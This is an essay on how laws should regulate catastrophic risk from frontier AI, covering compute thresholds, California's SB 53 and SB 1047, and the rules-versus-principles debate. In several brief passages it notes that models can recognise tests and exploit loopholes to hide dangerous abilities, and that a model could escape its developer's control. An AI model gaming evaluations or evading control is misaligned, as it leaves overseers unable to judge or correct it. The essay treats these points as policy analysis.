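# Proportionate regulation of catastrophic AI risk: flexible, calibrated rules and uniform mandatory requirements

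## What is being regulated, and three choices that are often confused

The regulation of catastrophic AI risk is a young branch of law that aims to keep the most capable AI systems from causing mass casualties or very large economic damage. It covers a small number of models, the companies that train them and a short list of possible disasters, but not most of what people mean by AI regulation, such as rules on biased hiring software or deepfakes. Lawmakers who agree that these disasters call for a law still disagree about how detailed it should be, which developers it should bind, and how much it should let those developers choose their own precautions. These are separate decisions, though commentators often present them as a single choice between "flexible" and "mandatory" regulation.

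### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising research, whereas older systems did one. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer alters little by little to improve the model's output. The chips, data and specialised staff for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to review.

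Few organisations can pay that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its dataset *AI Chip Users* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. The dataset so far covers only American developers, but Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, based on their models.

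Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one arithmetic step on a computer. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of the Nvidia H100 common in AI data centres, would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. Thirty thousand of these chips running at that rate would need a little under six weeks.

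The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok-3 about 4.6 × 10^26, so GPT-4 falls between the two thresholds and Grok-3 exceeds both. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU threshold. Only two were estimated to exceed California's, and Epoch AI labelled one of those estimates speculative. All these estimates are rough because developers seldom publish their compute. Those that Epoch AI inferred from test scores were off by a factor of about two on average.

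### The disasters that lawmakers have in mind

In this field, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage from one event. Each statute sets its own figures. SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Science does not determine the casualty figure, and an earlier draft set it at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The single-incident condition probably matters more than the figure, because it excludes harms that accumulate across millions of users, however large the total. The law also limits the incident to particular causes, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human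 oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

People worry that an AI model could give an attacker the expertise they lack to build a biological weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A blocked attempt is weak evidence of how close the user was to a weapon. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step. An attacker must still obtain the materials, build and test the agent, and release it. But Guerra's team also studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on a private machine, where no company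 can block the user. The team found that these models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, at a cost that could fall below $50 a run. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of company safety practices, Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trails closed models in cyber capability by six to seven months. If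 that gap holds, a legislature worried about a frontier capability has about half a year before a comparable model is free to download.

Loss of control is the most speculative of these dangers. It refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It mainly concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by using tools and taking actions with little or no human guidance. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. But they were concerned about testing, because it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A government that plans to rely on tests has reason to care about this problem now, even if loss of control is remote.

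### Tests, plans and thresholds

An evaluation tests what a model can do or what it tends to do, and the two require different methods. To learn whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers try to elicit its best performance. To learn whether it would help, they ask and see if it refuses. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures refusals. It consists of 542 biology prompts written by subject experts and sorted into three tiers: topics that SecureBio thinks models should restrict, risky topics that it thinks verified researchers should be able to access, and ordinary biology. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. Results from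 a test on the day of release may therefore not hold later.

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. Most take an if-then form: if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, the developer will add stated protections. Anthropic adopted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, found that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed".

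The word "threshold" has two uses here. A coverage threshold is the measured level above which a legal duty applies. SB 53 sets one at 10^26 operations and adds a second, $500 million in annual revenue, to identify the "large" developers that must publish a safety framework. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

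A developer can usually estimate its compute before training begins, but it can find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold only by testing it, since abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably during training. Lawmakers therefore use compute thresholds, even though compute does not measure danger directly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Compute therefore serves as an initial filter, and a fuller risk assessment determines what else a developer must do. California's legislature set the coverage thresholds itself and left developers to set the capability thresholds.

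### Binding, specific, uniform

A legislature that has decided to act on these risks faces at least three choices about form. The first is whether the requirement is binding, so that a breach has legal consequences, or voluntary. The second is whether it is specific, with its content fixed in advance, or general, with content that someone decides case by case. The third is whether every firm it covers has the same duty or the duty grows with the risk.

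A rule is a specific requirement, such as "drive no faster than 70 miles per hour", and a principle is a general one, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". (Legal economists call a principle a "standard", which is easily confused with technical standards, the detailed specifications written by expert bodies.) People use "flexible" to mean voluntary, general or graded by risk, and then contrast it with "mandatory", which refers only to legal force.

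The choices vary independently. For example, UK financial services law, as Schuett and colleagues describe it, requires firms to show that fair treatment of customers is at the heart of their business model. This duty is very general, but it is still binding. SB 53 is partly similar. The Assembly's analysis of the earlier draft noted that it required developers to write safety plans but prescribed no particular standards for them.

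Rules can be detailed without being legally binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out measures developers can take to meet their duties under the AI Act, but companies choose whether to sign it, and the Future of Life Institute lists it among voluntary commitments. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents suggests human approval for high-risk actions, and China issues non-binding technical standards alongside binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*.

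A detailed rule can also treat different cases differently. American biosafety guidance assigns laboratory work to levels based on the biological agents involved and sets containment measures for each level, including the placement of handwashing sinks. SB 53 similarly sets different reporting deadlines depending on the danger. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines are fixed, but deciding whether a risk is imminent takes judgement.

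Legal force can also change while the content stays much the same. Companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of such commitments into accountability the state can enforce. The law makes the frameworks compulsory but prescribes little of their content.

A legal burden is proportionate if it suits its aim, is no heavier than necessary and is not excessive for the benefit. Grading duties by risk is one way to achieve this but doesn't guarantee it, because the duties may be too heavy at every grade. A light duty that applies equally to everyone may be proportionate too. Legislators can also grade duties by the size of the firm. California did so when it required a less stringent transparency report from frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, according to a later analysis for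 the California State Assembly. Size is a fair guide to which firms can handle the paperwork, but it is an imperfect measure of danger.

In American politics, "uniform" also often means having one national law in place of many state laws. The White House has proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would be uniform in this sense. A law that is the same in every state could still require far more of some developers than of others.

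### What each side argues

The main argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best. A legislature that writes them into law may well pick the wrong ones, and the models will change faster than the statute. Detailed mandates are also intrusive, because they move engineering decisions from the people who know the system to officials who do not. And a crude rule can be over-inclusive, meaning that it catches harmless cases, and so burden firms whose models pose no serious danger. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* made many of these points in October 2024. It asked for requirements that were "as surgical as possible" and warned that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic would itself have to follow the rules it was writing about, but the essay also called enforceable regulation important,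 because outsiders had no way to verify that a company was keeping to its plan.

The case for fixed requirements starts with companies' incentives. A phrase such as "reasonable care" is vague, so a regulator has little basis for showing that a company fell short. A company can nominally satisfy a general duty with a plan that commits it to almost nothing. Anthropic conceded in its essay that developers "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Competition makes this worse, since a developer that takes more care than its rivals may fall behind them.

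A July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, offers some evidence for this side. It found that published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

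The arguments concern different choices, and much of the disagreement comes from treating those choices as one. The retreat from pause pledges is good evidence against relying on voluntary promises. It is weaker evidence for detailed rules, although it should worry anyone who favours a general duty that lets developers rewrite their own plans. SB 53 allows this if they publish the change and a justification. The objection that requirements become outdated quickly applies to specific requirements, whether binding or voluntary. The objection that rules burden the wrong firms concerns coverage and grading, and a legislature could address it by raising the coverage threshold without making any rule less detailed.

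The two camps disagree less about grading requirements by risk than their slogans suggest. Anthropic wants safeguards that strengthen as models cross capability thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable and tiered by risk. Both also want more than voluntary promises. They disagree about specificity, meaning who decides what counts as an adequate precaution and whether that decision comes before or after the developer acts.

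## When the law should settle what it requires

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) asked whether it costs less to settle what a law requires before people act or afterwards, and which timing leads them to behave better. By "standards" he means principles. The article is about law in general and predates frontier AI by three decades, but its method shows which facts the dispute over AI rules depends on.

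### Writing a law, obeying it and applying it

In Kaplow's analysis, a government first writes a law. People then decide how to act, sometimes after paying a lawyer to tell them what the law requires, and an authority such as a court or an agency later applies the law to what they did. Somebody has to work out what the law requires in concrete terms, which takes research and argument. Rules cost more to write because the government does most of this work at the start, while principles cost more to interpret and apply because the government leaves the work to the people who must obey and the authority that judges them.

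Kaplow uses the example of hazardous chemicals. A government can study a chemical, decide how dangerous it is and write a rule for how firms must dispose of it, or it can set a principle that firms must dispose of dangerous waste with reasonable care. Under the rule, a factory manager looks the chemical up in a list. Under the principle, the manager has to find out how toxic it is and guess what a court would think reasonable, and if a dispute follows, the court has to go through the toxicology again. When thousands of firms use the same solvent, it is wasteful for each of them to repeat research that the government could do once. But if a thousand plants each make a different obscure compound, a government that wrote a rule for every compound would do a great deal of research that hardly anyone used.

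So rules work better than principles when cases are frequent and similar, but worse when they are rare and varied. Driving is among the most frequent and uniform kinds of regulated conduct, so a principle suits it poorly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which applies Kaplow's reasoning to fast-changing technology, cites Montana, where drivers had only to keep to a reasonable speed from 1995 until 1998, when the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague.

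Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is. A firm that has to guess may do too little because it hopes a court will be lenient, or too much because it fears the court won't be.

### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

A simple inequality captures the cost side of the argument. It is an illustration built on Kaplow's analysis, not a formula from the article. A rule pays if

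R < n × a × T

where R is the extra cost of writing the rule, n is the number of times a year that someone has to apply the law, a is the extra cost of applying a principle once, and T is the number of years before the rule is obsolete. The right-hand side is the total that the rule saves over its life.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $5 million more to write than a principle, but each application of the principle costs an extra $50,000 for the time of lawyers, experts and officials. If the law applies 20 times a year and the rule lasts one year, the rule saves only $1 million of the extra $5 million it cost to write, so the principle is cheaper. If the law applies 200 times a year and the rule lasts five years, the rule saves $50 million and is far cheaper. The two break even at 100 applications, however many years those take.

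An application here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires. A developer applies the law when it asks its lawyers whether a planned release is legal, even if no official ever hears about it. Counting only court cases would make n, the number of applications, far too small.

Writing a rule takes more than research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that criteria for certifying AI models in the United States would probably count as rules of general application, which an agency must publish for public comment before adopting. Military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies are exempt, and AI rules could quite possibly fall under one of these exceptions. Lawmakers also have to agree, which Colin Diver counts as a separate burden in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). Agreement gets harder as more people must agree and as their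 values differ more. A legislature that would argue for years over a number can often agree quickly on the word "unreasonable", so a vague statute is weak evidence that the legislators thought vagueness was best.

Rules look worst when technology changes fast, because fast change shortens T. *Law Proofing the Future* treats clarity as a rule's greatest strength, but also as a liability when the technology moves quickly and rewriting the rule is slow and expensive. Cheaper revision shrinks the problem. If a regulator could update a rule for $500,000 instead of $5 million, the update would repay its cost after ten applications, and it would matter much less that it lasted only a year. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, calls for a frontier AI regulator that can adapt its rules so that they neither become rigid nor impose needless burdens.

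### Rules that miss their target

The inequality assumes that the rule and the principle would lead to the same result in every case, but they seldom do. Most rules are under-inclusive as well as over-inclusive, meaning they also miss cases they should catch.

Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the danger of letting them continue outweighs the cost of replacing them. It could bar pilots from flying commercial airliners after they turn 60, or bar anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and disqualify pilots whose results fall in certain ranges. Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets some unfit pilots of 55 keep flying. The ban on unreasonable risk seems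 to match the purpose, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables might be clear and accurate, but they would be laborious to use. Diver found no version that was clear, easy to apply and well fitted to its purpose.

The misfit often arises because rules rely on measurable proxies for danger, such as training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that useful thresholds are compromises between what ought to trigger scrutiny and what can be measured.

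Two more terms bring these effects into the inequality. Let m be the extra loss per application when the rule fits worse than the principle would, and let c be the gain per application because firms obey a clear rule better than a vague one. A rule then pays if

R < n × T × (a + c − m)

Frequent use favours a rule only if the rule fits tolerably well. In the earlier case, 200 applications a year for five years make 1,000 in all. If a is $50,000, c is $20,000 and m is $40,000, the rule saves $30,000 per application, or $30 million in total, which still exceeds the $5 million it cost to write. But if m is $100,000, the rule loses $30,000 per application, or $30 million on top of the cost of writing it, and further applications add to the loss.

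The pilots' case shows how large m can get and how hard it is to know. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted the age-60 limit in 1959, when it expected only 80 airline pilots to reach that age by 1962. By the early 1980s, 500 to 1,000 were reaching it every year. The pilots' union, long the limit's main critic, put the cost of training a replacement at $250,000. If all those pilots had been fit to keep flying, training their replacements would have cost $125 million to $250 million a year. The real loss was smaller, since some were unfit and all would have retired eventually.

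Diver still thought it defensible to keep the limit. A study ordered by Congress examined a wide range of medical and simulator tests and found none that could predict failing performance well enough to replace age. Judging pilots case by case would have returned many good ones to the cockpit, but also some dangerous ones. The crude limit, adopted for want of anything better, lasted 48 years, until Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007. Rules can stay in force long after they stop fitting, and the losses continue until the rules change.

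A principle fits its purpose perfectly on paper, but the officials who apply it may misread it, as Diver points out. A ban on "unreasonable risk" is over-inclusive in practice if a nervous official grounds everyone with high blood pressure. In their comparison of rules and principles for frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues say that principles are usually neither over- nor under-inclusive, which therefore seems too generous. The value of m depends on the difference between the errors of the people who write a rule and the errors of those who would apply a principle.

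### Crude rules and detailed rules

Kaplow's analysis separates two questions that critics of AI legislation confuse when they make the common objection to "one-size-fits-all" rules. The first is whether the law gets its content before people act or afterwards. The second is how complex that content is, meaning how many differences between cases it takes into account. A rule can be as complex as its author likes. Diver's medical tables are a rule, since they fix everything in advance, but they treat a pilot with good eyesight differently from one without. A principle, in turn, would be as crude in practice as the age limit if every official came to understand "unreasonable risk" as "over 60".

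It is therefore unfair to compare a simple rule with a principle that a thoughtful judge applies to every detail of a case. The rule would look worse because it is simple, and its author could have written a more complex one.

A law might require the same biology tests for every covered model. A developer whose model was trained without any biological data could reasonably call that requirement one-size-fits-all. The legislature could answer the complaint with a more complex rule that is still fixed in advance, such as one requiring the tests only for models that score above a stated level on a short screening exam.

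However, each distinction makes a rule harder to write and to navigate, and the author has to know which distinctions matter. A critic who says "nobody knows yet which tests are useful for which models" is making a different and better argument than "one size doesn't fit all". The critic's argument is for waiting until there is more information, and it applies even more to detailed rules than to crude ones.

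### What firms do with the freedom they get

Kaplow's framework covers what it costs to find out the law and how well people obey it. Schuett and colleagues also consider how rules and principles affect the way a developer does its safety work. They place individual requirements, rather than whole laws, on a spectrum from rules to principles, so a single statute may contain both a strict reporting deadline and a very general duty of care.

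Rules generally give developers more legal certainty, which helps them plan long-term investments. Principles leave the regulator more room to be biased or arbitrary. But Schuett and colleagues note that certainty doesn't always favour rules, because a company may spend a lot checking its compliance with a long list of technical requirements, and some principles are easy to follow. Certainty is probably worth less to frontier developers than to companies in most industries, because they can afford good lawyers and can call the regulator.

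Rules can also encourage box-ticking, where a firm does what the text requires but ignores its purpose, or looks for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected an official test and cut emissions only during the test. American law already banned such software, so Volkswagen was breaking a rule as well as gaming one, but the case still shows the danger of a fixed test that everyone knows in advance. The danger is greater with AI, since some models can distinguish a test from real use. A regulator free to change its tests without notice would be harder to fool, and a general duty to show that a model is safe leaves more room for such changes than a statute that prescribes the test.

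Schuett and colleagues think principles are better for innovation. A developer that must run a prescribed test has little reason to invent a better one, but it can benefit from a new method if the law only requires its model to be safe. This matters a good deal because many AI safety practices are immature. But if regulators recognise only familiar methods, a cautious company will copy its competitors because that is the easiest choice to defend.

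The clearest advantage of rules is that they are easier to enforce. An official enforcing a rule checks whether the developer ran the required test, while an official enforcing a principle must judge whether everything the developer did was consistent with a general aim. That takes more skill and time for each case, and the developer will have experts ready to argue that it complied. Principles also shift some of the responsibility for safety from the government to the company, which Schuett and colleagues warn can leave gaps in which nobody is accountable. They still propose starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

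### How well frontier AI fits the model

Frontier AI at first seems a clear case for principles. A few companies release a few models, the models differ, and what counts as good practice changes from year to year, so n and T in the inequality are both small.

Epoch AI counted 33 models above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025, or about fifteen a year since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. At that rate, if a rule is applied once per model, it would take nearly seven years to reach 100 applications, the break-even point under the invented costs used earlier. A detailed rule about AI testing probably wouldn't last that long.

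But the answer depends heavily on what one counts. A developer makes many decisions about each model, such as when to start training, who may use the model internally, how to guard the weights, and whether to release an update. If the law applies to ten such decisions per model, n rises to 150 a year and the rule breaks even in eight months. The figure for a is just as uncertain. Deciding whether a frontier developer took reasonable care might require months of work by scarce specialists, and if that cost $1 million each time, the rule would need only five applications to break even. It makes sense to write a rule if the answer for one model mostly holds for the next, but a rule can settle little if every model raises new questions.

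Some requirements become outdated faster than others. A prescribed set of test questions may be useless within a year because models have learned to answer them all. A deadline for reporting a serious incident has no technical content to become outdated, and it applies in the same way to every developer. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports fixed rules for reporting, even if it supports principles for testing.

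Uncertainty is a weaker argument for principles than it may seem. A legislature that doesn't know which safeguards work will write bad rules, but a court or regulator that doesn't know will also make bad decisions under a principle, as the pilot example shows. Waiting helps if knowledge arrives in the meantime, or if the developer knows more than the government and has good reason to use what it knows. If neither is true, a crude rule may do no worse than case-by-case judgement, and it will cost less to apply.

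The two kinds of error also do very different amounts of harm in this field. Diver expects sensible officials to avoid simple rules when mistakes would do great harm, as mistakes about catastrophic risk could. However, a legislature might deliberately choose a simple, strict rule, accepting that it will burden some safe models so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. *From Turing to Tomorrow* offers some support for this, since it expects most of the economic gains from AI to come from practical uses rather than model development. If so, a burden on developers would cost the wider economy less than the importance of AI suggests, though delays at a few developers would also hold up everyone who builds on their models.

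The most serious difficulty with applying a principle after the event is that some harm is irreversible. The authority settles what the law required only after somebody has acted. That is tolerable for a chemical spill, because the victims receive compensation and other firms learn from the decision what to avoid. But no payment can undo mass deaths, and no developer could pay for a large enough disaster. A company with $100 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion of damage could cover at most a tenth of it, so the threat of liability gives it less reason to be careful than the damage would justify.

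A principle of this sort also becomes clearer as courts apply it to cases. "Reasonable care" on the roads has a fairly definite meaning because courts have ruled on so many collisions. Nobody wants to wait for a series of catastrophes to learn what it means for a frontier model. A safer way to clarify it somewhat would be for an authority to punish careless conduct that happened to do no harm, but the authority would first have to find out about that conduct.

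*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for contracts that would put AI laboratories under outside supervision, generalises the worry. It reviews mechanisms of control from older fields and concludes that all of them grew up around slower activities, whose risks people could describe in advance and whose harms they could mostly undo. When harm cannot be undone, somebody has to decide whether a precaution is adequate before the developer acts. This does not show that rules are better, because a rule that requires the wrong safeguard will not prevent a disaster, however early the legislature wrote it.

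### Deciding case by case, but in advance

A supervisor can make that decision without a detailed rule. The law states a general aim, the developer explains how it will meet the aim, and an official judges the explanation before the model is released. This settles in advance what the law requires for that release, without trying to settle it for all releases. In terms of the inequality, the government avoids most of the cost of writing a rule but pays to apply a principle each time, which is affordable with fifteen models a year.

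Diver found that governments already tend to work this way. Licensing criteria are usually vaguer than prohibitions, and Diver thinks this is for good reasons. A prohibition has to tell a large public how to behave, while a licensing criterion mainly helps an official predict what an applicant will do, which often depends on many circumstances. Licensing cases are also few and large. In the 1970s the US Comptroller of the Currency, who decides whether a new national bank may open, received only about 120 formal applications a year and kept the decisions under tight central control. Precise criteria would have taken a lot of work to develop and would have saved little.

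The same example shows what can go wrong. The Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1965, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980, all under an 1864 statute that gave almost no criteria for granting a charter. The economy and the applicants changed over those years, but so did the Comptroller's attitude to competition. A Senate committee complained of favouritism and arbitrary decisions, pointing to frequent disagreement among the agency's reviewers and to economic forecasts that were badly wrong. The agency also seldom explained its decisions, so little precedent developed. If an AI supervisor published its reasons, each decision would make the principle a little clearer to the next developer, and over time the reasons might become something close to rules.

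A supervisor who checks a model only once, just before release, may miss dangers that arise earlier or later. Thieves can steal a model's weights while it is still in the laboratory, and a model can escape its developer's control before release. A model's behaviour can also change after release, as SecureBio's repeated tests found.

A supervisor who must approve a model before it is in wide use will know less about it than a court would years later. *Who Can Say No?* concedes that its own scheme still requires judgement under uncertainty, since a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. But when a catastrophe would be irreversible, it is still better to have the less informed decision in time.

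## Which developers and models the law should cover

An official can judge fifteen models a year case by case, but only after the law has set coverage thresholds that determine which fifteen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that American banking law also uses thresholds, with the Federal Reserve giving closer scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The report recommends choosing a measure that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups would then base coverage on company size, and a law against catastrophic misuse would base it on what models can do. In practice, governments have mostly settled for training compute.

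### What a threshold can measure

In 2026 Illinois joined California and New York in covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placing heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Other laws and bills base coverage on training cost, tested capability or what people use the AI for.

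| Trigger | Cost of measuring | When it is known | How to avoid it | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, once the law says what to count | Before training | Build on an existing model, or compute more at the time of use | Catches more models, but misses efficient ones |
| Training cost | Low, but depends on the prices assumed | Before training | Creative accounting | Lets larger models through as computing gets cheaper |
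| Company revenue | Almost nothing | After each financial year | Split the company | Catches more firms as the industry grows |
| Tested capability | High | During or after training | Test badly, or not at all | The danger stays the same, but the tests become outdated |
| Type of use | Low for one use, high for millions | When someone deploys the system | Describe the use differently | Misses uses that nobody foresaw |

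The argument for a compute threshold is that it exempts nearly all developers. Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. But the law has to define which computation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computation that produces artificial training data, or the work a developer repeats after a run crashes. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and has to repeat a fifth of it. Counting the repeated work brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26, which exceeds California's threshold, but without it the run falls below the threshold. Two states with the same threshold could therefore cover different models.

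If the price of computing halves, a $100 million cost threshold exempts models trained with up to twice as much compute as before, while a fixed compute threshold starts to cover firms with half the money. A bill can combine the two thresholds so that it covers only training runs that are both large and expensive.

A revenue threshold can miss a dangerous developer. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet would escape the heavier duties in all three states, however capable its models are.

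Tested capability is the criterion closest to the danger itself, but Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. The EU uses capability as a second route to coverage, alongside a compute threshold. Officials can designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This avoids some of the problem, because a developer above the compute threshold is covered even if it neglects its tests.

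The EU applies use-based rules to a separate category of "high-risk" systems, such as those for credit scoring. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that general-purpose models are treated separately because they may be dangerous before anyone knows what they will be used for. Use-based laws can also apply very broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. A sensible court might have rejected that reading, but companies would have had to wait for a ruling.

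### The dispute over SB 1047

Most of these arguments came up in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

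Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. It also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. A violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

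Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill judged models by cost and size instead of actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict requirements to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

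The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered the message line by line. He argued that the bill hardly imposed rigid technical demands, since it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. He also argued that rules about uses could not prevent a catastrophe, since people will use a capable general-purpose model for anything it can do, and nobody can enforce restrictions on a model whose weights are public. He doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote, because the governor had earlier worried about the bill's effect on small developers and would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered them too.

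Mowshowitz's description of the bill is only partly right. Its deadlines, audits, signed compliance statements and shutdown capability were uniform requirements for every covered developer, whatever its model could do. Developers had flexibility in choosing tests and safeguards, and the bill required cybersecurity "appropriate in light of the risks". But a developer's protocol had to be good enough, if carried out, to meet a duty of reasonable care, so a company that faithfully followed a weak protocol could still have broken the law. A court could compare the protocol with those of rival developers.

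Newsom's two complaints support opposite changes to the law. The danger of small models is a reason to cover more of them, which would add to the regulatory burden, while the harmless work that large models often do is a reason to cover less. The first complaint identifies a real gap, though the veto left the bill's protections in place for no models, large or small. The second is weaker because SB 1047 would have put its duties on the people who built a model and the operators of large computing clusters, not on a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails.

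A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold, dropped the $100 million test and added the revenue test. Model size had probably never been the main obstacle to his signing a bill, though he may instead have changed his mind about compute.

### How compute thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold works less well over time. More models exceed it as developers train bigger ones, and the models below it become more capable as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute.

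Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. It projected from past trends that there would be about 10 such models by 2026, about 30 (range 10 to 80) by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm briefing from July 2026, put the current number at only a handful, but it repeated the 2025 projections, so its count may also be out of date.

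The EU's lower threshold has become outdated faster. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above it from twelve developers, including the oil company Saudi Aramco, and could not rule out another 22. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

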